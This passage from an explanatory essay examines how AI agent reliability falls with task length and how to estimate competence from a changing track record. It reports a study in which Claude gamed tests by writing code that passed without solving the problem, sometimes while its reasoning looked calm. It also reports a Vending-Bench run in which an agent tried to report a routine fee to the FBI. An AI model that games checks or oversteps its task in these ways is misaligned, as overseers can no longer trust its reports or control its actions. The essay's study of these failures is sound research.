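Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the odds of success on a 15-minute task are 60/15, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. The 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β were 0.8, it would be between a sixth and a fifth. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons.

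The gap is wide because tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent, and because the agent is inconsistent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the mixed results show unreliability, so a short 80% horizon, like a low pass^8, can also reflect missing skills.

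Horizons have grown quickly. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as about four hours. METR warns that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

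METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in the full title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

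Horizons on real work can be much shorter than METR's. Naam used figures from two developers to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled people who were new to each project. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the code's maintainers. At those rates, a task that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes.

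### A half-life for AI agents

It isn't obvious why an agent that can do one day's work can't do two days' work by repeating the process. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation based on a constant hazard rate, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

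With a constant hazard of λ per minute, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

which is the law of radioactive decay. Setting S(t) to one half gives a 50% horizon of ln 2/λ, the agent's half-life. Setting it to any other success rate p gives a horizon of −ln p/λ. Dividing the second by the first removes λ:

$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

For p = 0.8 the ratio is 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/690. An agent with a one-hour half-life should then reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person 52 seconds or less.

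The model fits tasks made up of many steps, where failing any one step fails the whole task. Ord thought it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. The model predicts a third, which he considered close enough given the noise. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicted a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was more than 20%.

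In early 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to the same kind of data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

The scale s sets how long tasks can be before success becomes unlikely, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, as it does for components with early defects, and rises if k is above 1, as it does with wear. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model. The strongest models had a k between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had a k of about 0.37. He suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through its early part rarely fail later. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but not a lower k.

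This changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard probably falls during a task. The table shows what this would mean for three imaginary agents, each with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
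| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |

A falling hazard means that more of the failures come early, which helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the available data about equally well. Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven of the language models. But Ord notes that the fitted Weibull curves give a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. A buyer who needs 99% success therefore can't rely on either curve's figure.

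### What repeated runs add

The fits may not show a falling hazard, because METR's curve compares different tasks rather than following one task from start to finish. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but half of the tasks at each length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 200 minutes. The agent will succeed on about 41% of one-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that matched the one-hour result would predict 17% at two hours. The agent fails nearly all of the hard one-hour tasks, so most of its successes come from easy tasks, which it is also likely to complete at two hours.

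Ord had mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Heathcote and his colleagues found the same problem with averaged learning curves.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working on the company's own research succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the hazard of failure were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, giving about 21% for the longer tasks. But success also ranged from 79% when agents monitored training runs to 25% when they wrote code for running finished models, so a mixture of easy and hard work could explain why the rate fell less than a constant hazard predicts.

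Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. Any METR-type curve with β at or below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazards rise. More data of the same kind would make the curve more precise but wouldn't settle which explanation is right.

Repeated runs of the same task can help. If a task has a constant hazard λ, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is

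$$e^{-\lambda t} \times e^{-\lambda t} = e^{-\lambda (2t)}$$

which is the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This holds for every task, so it also holds for the average, whatever the mixture. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed 33% of the time, the same as the single-run rate at two hours. If the hazard falls during a task, the matching single-run task is more than twice as long. If the hazard rises, it is less than twice as long. For Weibull hazards, it is longer by a factor of 2 to the power 1/k.

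Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model whose 95% interval showed a falling hazard. In the older data release, the intervals for all five of the strongest models indicated a hazard that does not fall on average, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. That comparison matters because a fault affecting a whole batch would make its runs agree more often, which could look like a rising hazard. In the newer release, three of the five models that Zhao could test this way gave the same result. None of the ten strongest models gave that result when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

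Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who used the same METR data and found that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With constant hazards, it would be four times shorter.

The test depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. The runs must be independent, the mixture of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and METR's curve must have the right form. Most importantly, a two-hour task must resemble a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. If longer tasks are made of harder work, an apparent rise in the hazard may only mean that difficulty grows faster than the time humans need.

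*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Drew Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives some reason to worry that a minute of human time is too uneven a unit to support precise claims about hazards. Difficulty for AI models hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

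Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the derivation, but the step with two runs is easy to check by hand. On present evidence, the case for a falling hazard has lost its main support, and the case for a rising one is suggestive at best. An hour without failure is therefore not enough reason to supervise an agent less closely. Settling how the hazard changes would take experiments that run the same task at several lengths.

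### Errors that feed on earlier errors

Some experiments follow agents step by step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they told the model which words to look up, and the model had to add the numbers to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any decline must come from carrying out the steps. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it would have the same chance of completing 693.

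In practice, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the conversation to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the hundredth turn. Models made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes. The smaller models also became less accurate as the conversation grew longer, even when the history contained no mistakes. Length had little effect on the largest models, but they still did worse when the history contained mistakes.

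A language model learns to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so a record full of wrong sums may make another wrong sum more likely. Models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, so it is avoidable.

These results don't directly contradict a constant hazard rate, which describes the chance of a first failure, because this effect begins only after something has gone wrong. It matters most in tasks where a small mistake doesn't cause the whole task to fail. An agent that misreads one file in the first hour could still finish the job, but each further mistake adds to the errors in the record it works from.

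Agents have become better at escaping such loops. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, while the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small and o1 was failing at harder tasks, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the models failed differently than that they became more persistent.

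### Breakdowns in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents over much longer periods by having them run a simulated vending machine. An agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. Each decision was simple, but a run could last months of simulated time and take more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

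Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it ended with $476, less than it began with. Every model had some runs that went wrong. Typically, the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived before it had, tried to fetch stock that wasn't there, and then gradually stopped running the business. In one run Claude decided to close the business, found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Agents rarely recovered from these failures.

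A misunderstanding that the agent then treated as fact fits the examples better than a lack of memory does, and resembles what happened in Laban's conversations. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when a run went wrong and when this limit began to apply.

Newer models have done much better. In Vending-Bench 2, a harder version from the same company, Gemini 3 Pro started with $500 and had an average of about $5,500 after a simulated year. The strange episodes of early 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how current agents behave. But they show why an average doesn't reliably predict the result of a single long run, since the same model with the same instructions could more than quadruple its money in one run and lose some of it in another.

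### Changing data, new versions and service faults

Over months of use, a model can get worse because the world changes while the model stays the same. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four common kinds of predictive model on 32 datasets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. Performance declined over time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some cases the errors mainly became more variable.

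*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a program in 2020 that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the program was raising too many false alarms. In Sosa's terms, the program's situation had changed while its code stayed the same. The usual remedy is to retrain the program on recent data, but an agent built on a language model may sometimes need only up-to-date documents.

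Developers also replace one version of a model with another, often under the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. They first reported that accuracy fell from 98% in March to 2% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. They tested numbers that were not prime as well, and found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost none prime. Neither version could tell primes from other numbers, so the model's usual answer had changed but it had not lost a skill. The change would still have caused problems for a company whose software depended on the old behavior.

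A service can deteriorate even when nobody means to change the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained why users had complained about its Claude models that August and September. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

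Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults also affected users unevenly, because once the system had sent a user to the wrong kind of server, it tended to send that user's next requests there too. One customer could have problems for a week while another noticed none, and an average across all users would have described neither customer's experience. The models kept their skill throughout but were in bad condition, much like Devitt's carpenter, except that engineers could restore them by correcting the faults.

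The software around a model can have similar effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced complaints about its programming tool to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, told the model to be briefer, and introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made Claude seem forgetful. Customers who used the same models directly, without the tool, were unaffected.

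These cases resemble the early part of the bathtub curve more than the end. Each update, like a new aircraft part, can introduce new defects, and the hazard may jump on the day of the change. A customer should therefore test an agent after every update as well as at regular intervals.

### Whether machines suffer from stress

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes episodes that resembled human stress, in which the model reasoned noticeably worse. An independent developer had connected the model to the game *Pokémon*. When the model's creatures were close to defeat, its written reasoning kept returning to the need to heal them or escape, and Google described it as simulating "panic". During these episodes, it stopped using a tool for finding routes for long stretches, although it had used the tool successfully before. People watching online learned to recognise the episodes.

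This behaviour resembles that of a person who forgets her training in an emergency, but the evidence for a common cause is weaker. Google reported a correlation that observers had noticed during play, without a controlled test. The creatures were in danger when the game was hard, and a model may reason worse in hard positions whatever it writes about them. Google also reported that Gemini tended to repeat old actions once its history became very long, and a history full of urgent remarks about healing might lead it to produce more of them without anything like stress.

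What a model writes about its own state is poor evidence of that state. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the experiment in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Their agents, which ran on small or older models, chose at each of 20 steps whether to give in or keep waiting. About 20% of the agents that gave in near the end cited tiredness or boredom, compared with 11% of all those that gave in. But nothing in a language model tires over 20 short steps. Agents told to act as children mostly cited cravings, while those told to act as elderly people mostly weighed costs and benefits. The explanations followed the role, and Bogdanov and colleagues sensibly treat them as text and not as reports of an inner condition.

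In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied a model's internal activity instead. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with different emotions and recorded the pattern of activity that went with each emotion. They then gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. The pattern for desperation grew stronger as the model's attempts failed. When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model cheated more often by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Strengthening the pattern for calm made it cheat less.

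This is better evidence than the Pokémon report because the researchers changed the internal pattern and observed the effect. It supports a limited version of the analogy, in which repeated failure puts a model into a state that makes its work worse. The state can be hard to see, since the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels desperate. A pattern that represents desperation and affects behaviour could exist in a system that feels nothing, and their experiments were not designed to test whether the model feels anything.

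The analogy is least useful for predicting recovery. The patterns mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that point, rather than a lasting mood. A new conversation will therefore usually clear a model's condition at once, whereas Belenky's sleep-deprived volunteers needed days to recover.

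## Estimating competence from a changing track record

A customer thinking of hiring the carpenter can't see his skill or reliability, so she has to infer them from which of his past jobs went well. Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, call the hidden qualities krypta and the visible signs manifesta. They would like machines to judge human teammates in this way, but they know of no method that has yet succeeded in tests with real people.

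The inference is fairly easy while the hidden qualities stay the same. Suppose instead that the carpenter did 95 of his first 100 jobs well, then started drinking and did only four of the next ten well. If he still had a 95% chance of success on each job, he would do that badly in about one in 360,000 runs of ten jobs, so we can rule out bad luck. His chance of doing the next job well is much less clear.

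### Counting jobs and forgetting old ones

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a way to rate traders on sites such as eBay. If a trader has S successes and F failures, the estimated chance that the next deal goes well is

$$\frac{S+1}{S+F+2}$$

The formula comes from assuming at the start that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updating on each result. The updated beliefs form a beta distribution, and the formula gives its average. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a stranger starts at 0.5, and one good deal raises the estimate to 0.67 instead of 1.

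The carpenter's estimate is 96/102, or 0.94, after the first 100 jobs and 100/112, or 0.89, after the next ten. The beta distribution gives a 95% range for his success rate, which is now roughly 0.83 to 0.94. This range is narrow because the record contains 110 jobs, but it is misleading because it assumes that one success rate applied to all of them. If he went on succeeding 40% of the time, the estimate would fall to 0.5 about 450 jobs after he started drinking.

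Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor. Before adding each new result, the customer multiplies both totals by a number below 1, such as 0.9. A result from ten jobs ago counts for about a third as much as a new one, and one from 50 jobs ago for almost nothing. After the first 100 jobs, the carpenter's totals are about 9.5 successes and 0.5 failures. Over the next ten jobs, these shrink to 3.3 and 0.2, and the new results add 2.6 successes and 3.9 failures if the good and bad jobs are evenly spread. The estimate is then 6.9/12, or 0.58. It would be 0.65 if the four good jobs came last and 0.51 if they came first.

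A forgetful customer responds quickly but throws away useful evidence. With a factor of 0.9, the two totals can never add up to more than ten, so a carpenter's estimate can't exceed 11/12, or 0.92, even after 10,000 perfect jobs. Before he started drinking, our carpenter was succeeding 95% of the time, but his estimate would have been 0.88. In an example from Jøsang and Ismail, 25 bad results follow 25 good ones. Counting them all equally gives 0.5, the same as for a trader with no record, while a factor of 0.9 gives 0.14.

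How much to forget depends on how often the agent changes, which the customer usually doesn't know. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, calculated the method's average error for an imaginary agent that moves between four states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. Forgetting nothing was best if the agent never changed state. It was also best if the agent changed state after most jobs, because the long-run average then predicted the next result better than the last few results did. Forgetting helped in between, when the agent tended to stay in one state for a while. But for agents that changed very rarely, the error was highly sensitive to the exact factor. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting makes sense only when changes are fairly infrequent, and they found no guidance in earlier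 work on how to choose the factor.

### A model with two states

If the customer thinks the carpenter is either well or impaired, she can include this in her estimate. Say he succeeds 95% of the time when he is well and 40% when he is impaired, and that before the bad run she thought there was a 2% chance he was impaired. He therefore fails 5% of the time when well and 60% when impaired, so each failure multiplies the odds that he is impaired by 12. Each success multiplies them by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42.

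One failure raises the chance that he is impaired from 2% to 20%, a second to 75%, and a third in a row to 97%. The whole run of six failures and four successes multiplies the odds by about 94,000, which makes it practically certain that he has been impaired. Putting the customer's current beliefs into the earlier formula for a carpenter who is sometimes on form gives an estimate of 0.40 for the next job.

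This model can also be used to estimate how reliable a carpenter will be on later jobs. Suppose an impaired carpenter has a 5% chance of recovering before each job, and ignore the chance of a relapse. The estimate is about 0.43 for his next job and about 0.75 for the twentieth job from now, because by then he will more likely than not have recovered. A customer who wants one door hung today should therefore use a different figure from a customer with six weeks of work. Equal counting and forgetting each give both customers the same figure.

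The model's weakness is that she had to assume the two states and their success rates. If the carpenter has injured his hand and can't hang a door at all, the estimate of his chance of success will still never fall below 0.40, even after 50 failures in a row. The model also can't represent a slow decline, or a run of door frames too warped for even a sober man to hang a door in. If she took the 40% figure from the last ten jobs, the estimate will naturally agree with them, and four successes in ten are compatible with any true rate from about 12% to 74%. A customer who had seen him through earlier bad spells would have a much better basis for the figure.

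ElSalamouny and colleagues favour models of this kind, called hidden Markov models, because they represent changes of state directly. Their example has two states, a very stable good one and a less stable bad one, which produce long runs of success separated by shorter runs of failure. That is a fair description of the carpenter, but they assume the hidden Markov model is correct when they calculate errors, so their calculations can't show that real people or programs behave like one.

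### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Equal counting and forgetting both fail to distinguish a carpenter who lacks a skill from one who has it but makes mistakes. Corbett and Anderson (1994) made this distinction in *Knowledge Tracing*, for a program that taught students to write code. The program treated each rule of the programming language as a separate skill and set exercises on a rule until it estimated a 95% chance that the student knew it.

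The method, now called Bayesian knowledge tracing, uses four numbers for each skill. L is the current chance that the student has it. The chance of learning it at each practice is t. The chance of slipping, or failing despite having the skill, is s, and the chance of guessing right without the skill is g. After a success, L becomes

$$L' = \frac{L(1-s)}{L(1-s)+(1-L)g}$$

and the method then adds the chance that the student learned the skill during that exercise:

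$$L_{\text{next}} = L' + (1-L')\,t$$

Suppose an apprentice carpenter has an even chance of knowing how to hang a door, and s is 0.05, g is 0.4 and t is 0.1. If his next door is good, L′ is 0.475/0.675, or 0.70, and the chance of learning raises it to 0.73. If the door is bad, L′ falls to 0.08, and the chance of learning raises it to 0.17. A failure moves the estimate further than a success because a skilled carpenter would rarely fail, while an unskilled one often succeeds by luck.

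Skill, experience and reliability match the variables in Devitt's model fairly well. L concerns skill, and s, the chance of slipping, is a kind of unreliability. Experience is a cause of competence rather than a component of it, because each practice is a chance to learn. But s is constant, so the method can't represent a carpenter who usually slips on 5% of jobs but slips on 60% of them this month.

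With the same values, the method does worse than simple counting on the record of 110 jobs. By the hundredth job, it puts the probability that he has the skill close to 1. Corbett and Anderson's version assumes that nobody loses a skill, so it treats the six failures as slips and forecasts a 95% chance of success on the next job. He probably does still have the skill, but the customer would get a crooked door. Assuming that skills are never lost was reasonable for students who practised a rule many times within a few days. *How Deep Is Knowledge Tracing?* (Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer, 2016) added forgetting to the method, along with other changes, and found that the extended version predicted students' answers about as well as a neural network did.

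It can also be hard to tell from results how much of a student's success comes from skill. Beck and Chang (2007) gave an example in *Identifiability* with a 10% chance of learning and a 5% chance of slipping. In one version, 56% of students start with the skill and the others never guess right. In another, only 1% start with it and the others guess right 53% of the time. Both versions predict that 53% of students will get the first exercise right, with the same average improvement afterwards. Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) replied in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* that each student's sequence of answers can distinguish the two. A student who has learned the skill will usually get the next exercise right too, while a lucky guesser often won't. Repeated runs of the same task similarly help distinguish skill from luck in AI agents.

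### Glicko-2

Chess players have long used the Elo system, which gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, objected that Elo treats every rating as equally precise. His system gives each player a rating that estimates playing strength, a rating deviation that measures how uncertain that estimate is, and a volatility that measures how much the player's strength tends to shift over time. As *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) explains, a newcomer starts with a rating of 1500, a deviation of 350 and a volatility of 0.06. The 95% range is two deviations either side of the rating, which for a newcomer is 800 to 2200.

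Programmers use a worked example by Glickman to check their own versions of his system, including Lib.rs' *glicko2* (2017). A player with a rating of 1500 and a deviation of 200 beats an opponent rated 1400, then loses to opponents rated 1550 and 1700. His expected scores were 0.64, 0.43 and 0.30, or 1.37 points in all. He scored 1, so his rating falls to about 1464. His deviation falls to about 152 because the three games provide some information about him. His volatility hardly changes because the results were not surprising.

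If he had played no games, his rating would have stayed the same and only the deviation would have grown, by the formula

$$RD_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{RD^2 + (173.7\,\sigma)^2}$$

where σ is the volatility. For an established player with a deviation of 50 and a volatility of 0.06, one idle period raises the deviation to 51, and it takes 69 idle periods to double it. If his volatility were 0.12, it would take about 17. Old results therefore go stale faster for players whose strength has moved around more.

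A customer can use the system to rate carpenters by treating each door as an opponent. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) describes a similar practice at the chess site Lichess, which gives Glicko-2 ratings to its puzzles as well as its players. The advantage over every method above is that success on a hard door raises a carpenter's rating more than success on an easy one.

Suppose all the doors are rated 1500. A carpenter who succeeds on 95% of them should be rated about 2012, and after 100 jobs his deviation, which measures the uncertainty in his rating, might be about 80. Glickman says that when results are inconsistent with a player's rating, the rating will change more than usual and the uncertainty will increase, because the player's skill may have changed. With ordinary settings, very little of this happens to our carpenter. If we enter the ten bad jobs as one period, his rating drops to about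 1825, which implies an 87% chance of success on the next door. His deviation falls slightly, from 80 to 77, when it should have risen. His volatility rises only from 0.0600 to 0.0603.

The reason is a constant that limits how fast the volatility can change, so that one unusual result doesn't distort the ratings. The calculation above sets it to 0.5. So does gno.land's *glicko2.gno*, a program that follows Glickman's steps and gives 0.3 to 1.2 as the reasonable range. The system catches up if the drinking continues. After three runs of four successes in ten, it puts his chance of success at about 66%, while counting all results equally would still put it at 82%.

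Glicko-2's three numbers correspond only loosely to Devitt's three parts of competence. The rating depends on results in actual games, so it reflects skill and condition together. The deviation measures the rater's uncertainty, not a quality of the player. Like experience, it depends on how much and how recently the player has played, but it grows during a break only because the evidence is getting old. Glicko-2 leaves an idle player's rating unchanged, although research on skill decay suggests that he would get worse.

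Volatility is the closest to reliability, and *Easy2Hard-Bench* describes a player with high volatility as behaving inconsistently from one rating period to another. But volatility doesn't measure inconsistency from one job to the next. The erratic AI agent that has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task would have a steady rating and low volatility, though its users never know which attempt will fail. Glickman seems to have seen a need for another measure. *Ratings Variability Measure* (Glickman, 2024) proposes a separate number for the US Chess Federation that describes how much a player's performance varies, along with the range of levels at which the player can play.

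The five methods give these estimates for the carpenter's next job:

| Method | After 100 jobs | After ten more |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Two states | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Glicko-2 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The estimates nearly agree while his competence is steady. Once it changes, they range from 0.40 to 0.95 on the same 110 jobs, only because the methods make different assumptions about how competence can change. The customer may do better to find out what happened to him than to refine the arithmetic. If she learns that he has been drinking, the two-state model is the right kind. If she learns that the last ten doors all went into warped frames, none of these estimates is much use for predicting how well he will hang an ordinary door.

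### How much a clean record proves

Unlike the carpenter's record, some records contain no failures, and the reliability we can infer from them depends on their length. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each trial, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is pⁿ. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 4.95% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. So we need at least 299 trials without a failure to claim 99% reliability with 95% confidence. For small failure rates, the number needed is about 3 divided by the failure rate, or about 3,000 trials for 99.9% reliability. If the agent fails once, claiming 99% reliability with the same confidence takes 473 trials instead of 299.

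The 95% means that an agent less than 99% reliable will fail this test at least 95% of the time. It isn't the chance that an agent that passes is at least 99% reliable, and the difference matters when many agents take the test. If 20 companies each test an agent that is exactly 99% reliable, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a clean record to advertise.

A clean record is weak evidence of competence when failures are rare and severe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If their death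 rate was about the same as the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025. Even with no deaths, that distance could only rule out death rates above about 2.4 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human figure. The record does include a death, from January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Human death rates include crashes of this kind, so anyone who leaves this one out because it would be odd to hold it against the Waymo has to adjust the human figure too.

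Injury rates are much easier to estimate because injuries are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a self-driving system matches human drivers, and 125 million miles would be enough to estimate its rate to within 20%. Waymo reported about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. The company made this comparison itself, but it used ample mileage. Deaths may not fall in proportion, since fatal crashes may have different causes from crashes that only injure people.

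Nobody asks a new human driver for evidence like this. At 13,500 miles a year, she would need more than 20,000 years to drive 275 million miles. We let her on the road after a short test because she resembles millions of other people whose death rate we know. In the beta model, this means starting with a long imaginary record instead of one success and one failure. A new kind of machine has no such population, so we have to rely more on its own record. But identical copies can pool their experience, so a thousand cars running the same software add to a single record.

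### Dependent trials, chosen tasks and new versions

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a company runs an AI agent ten times on each of 30 tasks and sees no failures in the 300 runs. If the agent always passes or always fails a given task, the nine repeats of each task add no evidence. The company then has only 30 independent trials, which support a claim of about 90% reliability on tasks of that kind, rather than the 99% that 300 independent trials would support. If the agent is somewhat inconsistent, the supported figure lies between the two. Fleets of cars have the same problem, because a thousand cars driving on the same clear day share the same weather and have not had a thousand separate chances to meet fog.

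Reports from other people can also depend on one another. Three neighbours who all praise the carpenter may be repeating what one of them said. Jøsang and Ismail let customers pool their ratings by adding up the successes and failures, but only if nobody's rating counts twice.

A track record is also evidence only about the kind of work it covers. A carpenter who turns away warped frames might do 99% of the jobs he accepts well, but have only a 60% chance of doing a job with a warped frame well. If 30% of a new customer's doors have warped frames, she should expect him to get about 87% of all her doors right. Companies often select tasks in the same way, giving an agent only the simple requests and passing the rest to staff. Waymo began in places such as Phoenix, where it rarely snows, so its miles there are weak evidence of how well it would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

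Sometimes the agent chooses its tasks in order to deceive. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by making honest sales and praising each other. The sale fell through when the buyer became suspicious. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable deals, so that a reputation earned by selling cheap items counts for less when the seller offers an expensive one. But no weighting would expose a robot like Devitt's, which is built to behave well until a set date.

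Software developers can also change an agent while keeping its name, so that the new agent inherits the old one's record. This happened when a new version of GPT-4 answered questions about prime numbers in the opposite way from the old one. Similarly, a football club can keep its rating after selling its best players, so *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) counts squad stability among the things that determine how reliable a team's rating is. Jøsang and Ismail worry about the reverse case, in which traders escape a bad record by changing their names, and they have to assume that nobody can do this.

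Discarding the whole record at every update would waste information, since most updates leave most abilities unchanged. A compromise is to apply a forgetting factor once, at the update, instead of after every job. If an agent had 95 successes and 5 failures, and the customer gives the old record a fifth of its original weight, it becomes 19 successes and 1 failure. The estimate falls only from 0.94 to 0.91, but it now responds much faster to new results. If the new version succeeds on four of its first ten tasks, the estimate drops to 0.75, whereas with the full record it would have been 0.89. The fraction is a guess, though a customer who has seen several updates can base it on how much the agent's results changed each time.

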